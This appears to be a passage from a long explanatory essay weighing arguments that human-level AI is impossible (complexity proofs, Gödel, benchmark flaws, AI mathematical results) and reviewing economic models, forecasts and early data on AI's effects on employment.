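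Landgrebe and Smith do better against people who think that human-level AI must be possible. One argument for that view is that brains obey the laws of physics, which computers can simulate, so a computer could do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, which nobody can measure. Another argument relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that training may never find the right weights. These replies show that human-level AI is not inevitable, but they don't show that it is impossible, because AI companies are not simulating brains particle by particle. Rapaport rejects the first step of the argument for the same reason, since an AI system can get results similar to a person's in a different way.

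Landgrebe and Smith also made a claim in the book that was easier to test, that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the book came out. Chatbots still misjudge some conversations, but they handle a far wider range than this claim suggested.

### Whether learning would take too long

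A task can be possible in principle and hopeless in practice. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains how computer scientists separate the two. They look at how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, *n*. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps, while trying every string of *n* ones and zeros takes 2<sup>*n*</sup>. When *n* is 100, these come to

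*n*² = 10,000 and 2<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>.

At a billion steps a second, a computer would finish 10,000 steps in a hundred-thousandth of a second and 2¹⁰⁰ steps in about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that learning to behave like a human from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and every learning method that anybody will ever invent. Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows, each pairing a situation with something a human might do in it. The task is to find a program that fits in the available memory and satisfies

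chance of a human-like response ≥ (human-like responses ÷ possible responses) + a small margin.

If people might do two of eight possible things in a situation, a program that guesses is right 25% of the time, and Ingenia's only has to do slightly better. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task this easy so that, if it is still intractable, building a real human-like system must be at least as hard. Their proof, which they call the Ingenia theorem, works by contradiction:

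1. Take a puzzle in which a source produces strings of ones and zeros, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some small, fast program predicts every label, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this puzzle is intractable.
2. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method.
3. Run the method on examples from the puzzle several times and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best one clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, none does.
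4. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Ingenia therefore has no fast learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that anything like a human mind is astronomically unlikely to be built within the next few decades, and call current AI systems "decoys". In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, Van Rooij and Guest go further and say the sun will die before anyone creates human-level AI through machine learning.

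Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the third step. The puzzle's data can follow almost any pattern, including ones unrelated to people, but Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. Similarly, a locksmith may be able to open every lock in town but not every lock that could be made. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure for a learner to use, such as the rules that people's chess moves follow.

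Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would rule out things computers can already do. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled pictures. The proof would then imply that no computer can learn to recognise those pictures, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would also imply that a computer can't learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

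This objection defeats the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues require that a computer could generate the data quickly, but Guerzhoy points out that a computer can also quickly generate scrambled codes, which no learner could predict. The journal that published the theorem has since published Guerzhoy's critique. Van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without answering the critique.

One could try to repair the proof by noting that people with pen and paper can carry out very hard procedures, so some human behaviour may be as unpredictable as the puzzle. Guerzhoy replies that the data could include the intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. Leaving them out could make the test unfair, since nobody can learn to predict coded messages without the key. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that people can build human-level AI by machine learning.

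Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that proofs of this kind assume that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Most computer scientists believe this, but no one has proved it. Guerzhoy also uses evolution to argue against these proofs, reasoning that if no physical process could produce talking people in a reasonable number of steps, such people would exist only by an extraordinary stroke of luck.

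Even a sound version of the theorem would apply only to imitating human behavior, which human-level AI doesn't have to do. Chess programs beat every human player partly with moves that no human would choose. Reinforcement learning also lets a system improve beyond human examples.

### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* that amounts to

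*G*: "*F* cannot prove *G*."

If *F* is consistent, it can't prove *G*. *G* is the statement that *F* can't prove *G*, so *G* is true even though *F* can't prove it.

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961, and later the mathematician Roger Penrose in books of 1989 and 1994, concluded that minds are not computers. They argued that a computer that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system, so there is a statement *G* that it can't prove. In their view, a human mathematician can see that *G* is true, and can therefore do something that the computer can't, whichever computer it is. The argument still has supporters, and Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) lists it among the serious challenges to the theory that the mind is a computer.

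The standard answer is that the mathematician knows less than Lucas and Penrose suppose. The mathematician can see that *if F is consistent, then G is true*, but *F* can prove that too. To know that *G* itself is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent, and nobody could tell this by inspecting a program complicated enough to match a human mind. The theorem also applies only to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. It therefore might not apply to a machine that reasoned as people do, mistakes included.

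Humans may have similar limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everybody except Lucas can say it without contradiction, but that doesn't make Lucas less intelligent. Turing had argued in 1950 that nobody has proved the human intellect to be free of such limits.

Penrose held that mathematicians know that their methods are sound, and suggested that brains use physical processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Nobody has found a brain doing this. Even if machines had such a limit, it would make little practical difference, because hardly any intellectual work involves a system's own Gödel sentence, *G*. Gödel himself wrote in a 1956 letter, which Aaronson discusses, that a fast enough method of finding proofs would let machines replace mathematicians' thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

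### What benchmark scores measure

Since none of these arguments proves that human-level AI is impossible, the best evidence is what AI systems can do. Developers usually report this as benchmark scores. Landgrebe and Smith say these scores are misleading, and they are right about several.

Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. An AI system writes a fix, and the software's own tests check whether it works. The best systems were scoring near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a part of the benchmark that people had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on that part. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected fixes that worked. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of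 the official solutions from memory, which strongly suggests that the solutions were in their training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

Tests that reject correct answers lower a model's score, while memorised answers raise it, so the audit shows that the scores are unreliable but not how good the models are. A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, draws on code that was not public. Leading models scored about 23% on it at first, compared with over 70% for similar models on the older benchmark. Some of that gap comes from contamination, but SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also longer and harder, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge.

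Other kinds of test have other problems. When researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing text, which is hard to explain unless they had already seen the questions. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one, let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. AI systems that grade other systems' answers tend to score longer ones higher. Landgrebe and Smith connect these problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

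In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that even honest success on benchmarks does not amount to general intelligence, because each benchmark tests particular abilities under controlled conditions. Some AI developers broadly agree. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) say in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that existing benchmarks cannot reliably measure how close AI is to human level. They propose testing ten mental abilities with questions that developers keep secret and outsiders verify, and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school.

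But evidence that a benchmark is flawed doesn't show that machines lack the ability it was meant to test. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and say the audits weaken the case for general intelligence in machines without showing that it is impossible. They also predict that machines will fail on new problems that developers have kept out of training, because machines can't handle sequences of text that their training did not include.

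### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of that prediction, since nobody can memorise a solution that doesn't exist yet. AI systems solved several famous ones in 2026. In many cases researchers also checked the proof with a program such as Lean, which verifies each step against the rules of logic, so a proof that only looks convincing fails.

One of these problems was how fast a computer can multiply two large square matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes about *n*³ steps for *n*-by-*n* matrices. Mathematicians had spent decades reducing the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes how an OpenAI system proved that it is exactly 2.25, an answer the system could not have reached by repeating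 what experts believed. For *n* = 10,000, leaving aside constant factors, that means a billion steps instead of the school method's trillion.

The same month, OpenAI's AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, according to Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The conjecture held that a short path along the edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026).

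It is less clear how much people contributed to OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September. The computer-checked solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute is about who had the idea first, and the proof is correct either way.

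These results contradict the prediction that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, while their argument is about the changing world people live in, but that would be a much narrower claim than the one they made. The results are harder for Lucas and Penrose to answer, because they chose mathematics as the subject in which human insight goes beyond any computer. Every consistent machine still has a *G* that it can't prove, but this hasn't stopped machines from settling questions that human mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

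Mathematics also suits machines unusually well because proofs are easier to check than the work in most jobs. A proof checker can reject every wrong attempt, so a developer can run thousands of agents and keep the one proof that works. If all 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, their combined running time was about a century.

### Where AI systems still fall short

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reports how often its agents completed work from its staff without help, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% in October, up from 23% in March, so they have improved quickly but still fail at more than half. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers models to users.

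Long projects are harder because errors add up. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, and nobody corrected any mistakes, the chance of finishing it would be

0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 2%.

At 79% per task it would be about 31%. This is only a rough illustration, because agents can notice some of their errors and try again, but it explains why people still supervise long projects. In September OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Landgrebe and Smith blame AI-written code for outages at Amazon in March 2026, but add that language models are very effective in programming when people review their output carefully.

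Long projects are much more manageable when the work can be checked. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes a project in which Claude wrote computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 software libraries. Such work has traditionally taken experts years.

AI systems also make mistakes on questions that most adults could answer by looking them up. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a test of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers about how and where to vote were wrong or out of date. Anyone who accepts Landgrebe and Smith's argument would expect such errors, because voting rules can change after training ends. But most of the answers were right, and developers can reduce the errors by having chatbots look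 up the current rules online.

For some abilities, there is little evidence on whether machines can match humans. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, social understanding and metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking). Managing a team for a year uses all four. A system could excel at mathematics and still be a poor manager, and current benchmarks would not show this.

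Physical work is difficult for a different reason, the lack of training data. The internet holds an enormous amount of text but no comparable record of how much force a plumber uses to tighten a fitting. Landgrebe and Smith think that much human skill is unconscious and practical in this way, and that nobody could ever collect suitable training data for it. The claim that nobody ever could is too strong, since robots can gather data by practising in the real world and in simulations. Driverless taxis already carry passengers through several American cities. Human-level AI covers only intellectual work, so a robot's failure to fix a sink would not count against it, but that failure would affect which jobs machines could take.

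## How automation destroys and creates jobs

When a machine takes over a worker's task, the worker may take on other tasks in the same job, find work elsewhere or end up without work. Unemployment rises only if people who want jobs can't find them. Official unemployment figures count only people who are looking for work, so they leave out those who have given up. The jobs objection therefore needs both evidence that AI can do people's tasks and a reason why those people would not find other work.

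### Three effects on the demand for workers

Economists often analyse automation with a model from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019). In it, production is a set of tasks, each done either by people or by capital, meaning machines and software. Suppose an insurance company buys software that reads claim forms. The clerks who used to read them have less to do, which is the displacement effect. Insurance also becomes cheaper to provide, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and both create more work for people. This is the productivity effect. The company may also need people for new tasks, such as investigating claims that the software flags as suspicious. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, because it brings people back into production.

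These effects need not balance in the model. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, automation always reduces workers' share of the value an industry produces, while new tasks always raise it. Using data on US industries, they attribute the slower employment growth of the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth.

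The strength of the productivity effect depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, *e*. In a simple version, halving the price multiplies the quantity sold by 2<sup>*e*</sup>. If AI halves the labour needed for each unit, and the price also falls by half, then

new employment ÷ old employment = ½ × 2<sup>*e*</sup> = 2<sup>*e*−1</sup>.

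With *e* = 0.5 the result is about 0.71, so 29% of the jobs disappear. With *e* = 1 employment stays the same, and with *e* = 1.5 it rises by 41%. Tax returns probably have a low elasticity, since a household needs only one a year however cheap it is. Software may have a high elasticity, because many firms would order programs they can't afford today.

The example makes an assumption that favours workers, which is that the price falls by the same proportion as the labour needed. If wages make up only half the cost, halving the labour cuts the price by a quarter, and employment falls by 23% even with *e* = 1.5. If a machine does all the work, employment in that industry is zero however much customers buy.

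### Bank tellers and telephone operators

Cash machines spread through American banks from the 1970s, and by 2010 there were about 400,000 of them. Over the 30 years to 2010, the number of bank tellers rose from 500,000 to about 550,000, according to MIT IDE (2016), a research brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. The economist James Bessen collected the figures. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, according to Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog. Tellers still became a smaller share of the US workforce, because other employment grew faster.

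Teller jobs have declined since 2010, although this case is often used to show that automation doesn't destroy jobs. Smartphones let customers pay bills and deposit cheques without going to a branch, so cheaper branches no longer helped tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and expects 13% fewer by 2035. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the fall since 2010 at nearly 30%, and advertised vacancies have dropped by almost two-thirds. Still, the delay mattered to tellers. Vanguard's chief economist points out in Fortune (2026) that cash machines were a much smaller threat to a mid-career teller in the 1980s than many forecasters had suggested.

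In the early 1900s, connecting telephone calls by hand was among the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the US network. Because AT&T converted cities at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could separate the effect of the switches from other changes, such as the Depression. Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but young women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to have work as before, because clerical and service jobs grew, including some new kinds of job.

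The operators themselves did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women from one census to the next and found that, a decade later, former operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they note that people at the time wrongly feared these opportunities for young women had gone for good. The operators' case supports the modest jobs objection, that people who lose their jobs may be worse off for years, but is evidence against the strong one.

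### Why human-level AI could be different

Young women found other jobs because mechanical switches could connect calls but couldn't type letters or serve customers. Human-level AI could, by definition, do nearly all the intellectual work in any new job as soon as the job existed. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs mostly combine old abilities in new ways. For example, writing instructions for chatbots was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do all the basic tasks can also do any combination of them. The history of automation is weak evidence about human-level AI because no earlier machine could also do the replacement jobs.

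Many economists would answer the job-loss objection with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country can gain from trading with another that is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft 20 contracts or check 10 invoices in an hour, while a person can draft 1 contract or check 2 invoices. The AI is faster at both, but in the time it takes to check an invoice it could draft 2 contracts, whereas the person could draft only half of one. As long as there is more work than the machines have time for, more gets done if the AI drafts contracts and the person checks invoices.

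The person keeps a job, but the cost of renting the machine limits the wage. The machine takes 12 minutes to check the two invoices that the person checks in an hour. If the machine rents for $50 an hour, no employer will pay the person more than $10 an hour. If the rent falls to $5, the limit falls to $1. Comparative advantage guarantees that a person's work is worth something, but not that it is worth enough to live on.

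This happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, and some small jobs didn't justify using a tractor or lorry, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and stabling. Unlike horses, people can learn new occupations, own the machines and vote for a share of the income the machines produce. Human-level AI would take away much of the benefit of learning a new occupation. Ownership and voting could protect people's incomes, but not their jobs.

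### Two models of wages after human-level AI

Korinek and Suh built a model in which tasks range from simple to complex, and machines take over the simple ones first. The tasks complement one another, like a car's wheels and engine, so more of one is of little use without more of the others. Automation helps workers while machines do only some of the tasks, because people become the scarce input for the rest. As machines take over more tasks, people crowd into the few that remain and wages start to fall. Building more machines raises wages again by making people relatively scarce, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

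If machines can do every task, people lose the race whatever the level of investment. Machines and people are then interchangeable, and output becomes

output = *A* × (machines + people),

where *A* is productivity. An extra person adds *A* to output, exactly as much as an extra machine, so the wage is *A*. With the model's starting values the wage is about 1.4 units before full automation and 0.5 after it, a fall of nearly two-thirds. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

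| Scenario | What machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising, along with output growth of about 2% a year |
| Human-level AI in 20 years | Every task | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Human-level AI in 5 years | Every task | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, but a long tail stays with people | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

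In the two human-level AI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. The simulations show what follows from the model's assumptions, and Korinek and Suh do not offer them as predictions. One assumption is that everyone works, however low the wage. Real people would stop looking for work if it paid too little to live on, so a collapse in wages could appear in statistics as people leaving the workforce.

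Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a less gloomy result about wages. Restrepo assumes that AI can do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. The model distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which the economy can grow without. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, despite comparative advantage. If only people checked invoices, in the earlier example, the machines would soon draft far more contracts than people could handle, and it would pay to put some machines on invoices too. From then on,

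a worker's wage ≤ value of one unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker.

This is the rental ceiling from the invoice example, applied to the whole economy. The ceiling doesn't rise as the economy grows, so workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be no lower than before human-level AI. He imagines a group of workers who withdraw to a zone without AI and carry on as before. They could always produce what they used to, so the AI economy must pay them at least that much. But the proof assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources, and that the old economy uses no computing power. Workers who also need land or energy would have to outbid the AI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that the argument fails in that case.

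That assumption explains most of the disagreement with Korinek and Suh, whose workers start with machines that make them more productive. Without machines, those workers would earn 0.5 units, the same as after full automation. Both models therefore imply that wages would not fall below what people could produce unaided, but today's wages in rich countries are far above that level. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) estimates that average returns to labour grew to about 20 times subsistence during the industrial age because labour was the bottleneck, and says there is no reason for this to continue once machines can replace labour.

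Scarce land or minerals make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns a tenth of all income to their model, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, where machines never take over every task.

### What could keep wages up

Computing power is still scarce. Restrepo puts the world's total at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> for one brain, that is enough to replace

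10<sup>21</sup> ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> = 1 million people,

compared with a US workforce of about 170 million. But the total rests on an estimate from 2023, and companies are now building single data centres of about that size. Scarce computing power would probably delay the fall in wages rather than prevent it. It would also make the change smoother. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is what holds automation back, workers move gradually from one task to the next. If better software is what everybody is waiting for, each breakthrough can cut some workers' wages overnight.

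Some customers will also want a person even when a machine does the job just as well. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic", with priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of it would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. How much of it there would be is uncertain. People pay to watch human chess players, but few would pay extra for a human to process their insurance claim. Restrepo doubts that parents of a sick child would refuse a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

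Physical work may give people more protection. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines need far more computation for walking or handling objects, which people find easy, than for much of what people find hard. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes Restrepo's model so that machines can't do some essential physical tasks at any price. Workers' share of income then settles at a positive level instead of shrinking to zero. Electricians might do well for years while office workers lost out. But former office workers would compete for physical jobs and push down the pay, and the protection would last only until robots became capable and cheap.

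Checking what AI produces may also remain human work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues against Restrepo that human verification will be the real limit on growth, because unchecked AI work can look valuable when it isn't. People would also decide what to aim for and take legal responsibility for the results. Much office work today already fits this description, but it is less convincing as a permanent source of jobs, since checking is itself intellectual work that AI could take over. Computers already check mathematical proofs without human help, though they can't do this for most business decisions.

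Employers may also take a long time to adopt AI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to explain their forecasts, and slow, uneven adoption was the most common reason they gave for expecting modest growth despite rapid technical progress. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Slow adoption gives older workers time to retire and younger ones time to choose other occupations. AI might spread faster than electricity did, because employers can rent it over the internet without rebuilding a factory. But they still have to reorganise their work around it.

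### Forecasts of job loss

Forecasters differ partly because they measure different things. The table compares the survey by Karger and colleagues with four other forecasts, including one by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Forecast | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Judged which of 702 occupations computers could take over, using experts' ratings and a statistical model | 47% of US jobs at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two |
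| Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | Estimated how many tasks AI can profitably do and how much it saves on each | Productivity grows an extra 0.07 percentage points a year |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Personal judgement | Half of entry-level office jobs could go and unemployment reach 10–20% within five years |
| Karger and colleagues, March 2026 | Survey of economists and other groups | 61% of adults working or looking for work in 2030, down from 62.6% in 2025 |
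| Goldman Sachs, October 2026, in Lichtenberg | Assumed that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, then used past automation to estimate job losses | Up to 9% of workers displaced, and slower hiring lowers employment by another 3% |

The economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could do, not how many employers would cut. Newspapers often reported their 47% figure as a forecast of unemployment, and that forecast has been wrong so far, since more Americans have jobs now than in 2013. The estimate was also too coarse to predict unemployment because it gave each occupation a single probability, even though computers often take over only some of a job's tasks.

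Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over a decade. That implies little displacement, because productivity would rise more if AI profitably took over a large part of people's work. But the calculation depends on what AI could do in about 2023, when it couldn't complete long programming tasks on its own. Goldman's estimate of 15% is about 20 times as large, though it has no fixed date. Much of the disagreement about jobs is therefore about how much useful work AI will do.

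Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has seen new AI systems before their public release and may understand their capabilities better than most economists do. That knowledge is less useful for predicting how quickly employers will reorganise, and he published no calculation that others could check. The five years run until 2030, so it is too early to call the warning wrong.

The survey is the most informative of the five about human-level AI, because Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly. In their rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most intellectual and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. If it happened, the median economist expected participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, to fall to 55% by 2050. With slow AI progress they expected about 59.2%, mainly because the population is ageing. The difference,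 applied to 270 million adults, is

(59.2% − 55.0%) × 270 million ≈ 11 million people,

which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. So even on an assumption close to human-level AI, the typical economist expects most people who want work to have it. But the economists were far from certain. Their combined forecasts for the rapid scenario put a 10% chance on participation below about 45%. Only 69 economists were in the final sample, and they answered before the AI advances of mid and late 2026.

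Goldman's estimate has risen from 6–7% in August 2025, although its assumption about productivity has not changed. The bank's economists expect little of the displacement soon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that they expect another year of little hiring and little firing. AI displacement should have a larger effect only after 2027, according to Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

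### Temporary and permanent unemployment

A forecast that 9% of workers will be displaced doesn't mean that unemployment will rise by 9 percentage points. If workers lose their jobs at a steady rate,

added unemployment = share displaced per year × average years out of work.

Goldman's economists have spoken of displacement over about a decade, which means 0.9% of workers a year if 9% are displaced in total. If each displaced worker took six months to find a new job, unemployment would be about 0.45 percentage points higher at any time. If the same losses happened within two years and finding work took a year, it would be 4.5 points higher. It would rise by the full 9 points only if none of the displaced workers ever found work and all kept looking.

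The job losses will probably be concentrated in recessions. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady during expansions, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover afterwards. Lichtenberg reports that in 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each point that national unemployment rose. Firms seem to put off automation until they need to cut costs, which is also when displaced workers have the most trouble finding new jobs. Low unemployment in good years is therefore weak evidence that AI won't displace many people later.

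The labour economist Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects AI to cause painful disruption, but not unemployment that is as high as in 2009–13 and lasts even longer. Berger objects that people who predict both very fast growth and mass unemployment rarely explain who or what all the extra output is for. One possible answer, from the models of human-level AI, is that owners of machines could spend their income on more machines and data centres, so the economy could grow without most people earning enough to buy what it produces.

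Permanent mass unemployment would require AI to do both old and new jobs for less than the lowest wage that people would accept or the law allows. Current AI can't do this in most occupations, and human-level AI could do it only if it were also cheap and, for physical work, came with capable robots. But even a temporary rise in a country's unemployment can leave some people permanently out of work. Young women in the 1930s found other jobs, but some of the telephone operators before them never worked again.

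## What employment data show so far

Economists have been looking for AI's effect on jobs since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Total employment is a poor measure of this effect because interest rates rose and the pandemic ended over the same period. Most researchers therefore check whether employment has done worse in occupations where AI could do much of the work than in those where it could do little.

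### How researchers measure AI exposure

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. One widely used measure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who took the tasks in an official US database of occupations and had people and the language model GPT-4 rate each one. A task counts if a language model could halve the time it takes without making the result worse:

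exposure = share of tasks a language model can speed up by itself + ½ × share it can speed up only with extra software.

If a job had ten tasks, and a language model could speed up four by itself and another four with extra software, the job's exposure score would be 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6. Researchers usually rank occupations by score and divide them into five groups. Software development is in the most exposed fifth, while cleaning and much manual labour are in the least exposed.

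A high exposure score does not mean that employers use AI or that they will replace anyone with it. Anthropic publishes an alternative measure based on the tasks people bring to Claude. Brookings, a research institute, points out in a review that several clerical occupations score high on exposure but low on actual use.

Workers exposed to AI also differ from other workers in ways unrelated to AI. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025) found that they are better paid, more likely to have a degree and less likely to be unemployed. A simple comparison between more and less exposed occupations may therefore reflect other changes that have affected graduates since 2022.

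### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

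Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed occupations. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed occupations kept pace, they would have had 110% of their November 2022 employment instead of 89%, so the shortfall is

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%.

The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Part of the 19% gap is job growth that never happened, so it is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere.

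This gap is too small to affect total employment much. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole difference between 110% and 89%, the missing jobs would come to at most

10% × 57% × 21% ≈ 1.2%

of employment in the sample. Total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses.

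Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people mostly have Claude do the task from those in which they mostly work on it with Claude. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but did not fall in the same way in the second. Among workers over 40, more collaborative use was associated with slightly higher employment. This is some of the best evidence that AI itself affects employment, because rising interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern.

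AI may reduce demand for beginners even though it often helps them most. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that an AI assistant in a large call centre raised the number of issues that novice and less skilled agents resolved per hour by 30% but did nothing for the most skilled. An employer whose beginners get through more work may need fewer of them, unless customers also want more of what they produce.

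### Other explanations for the gap

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes. One reason is that education may explain part of the gap. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference fell to 9 points and was only weakly significant. This adjustment gives a better estimate if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger figure is better.

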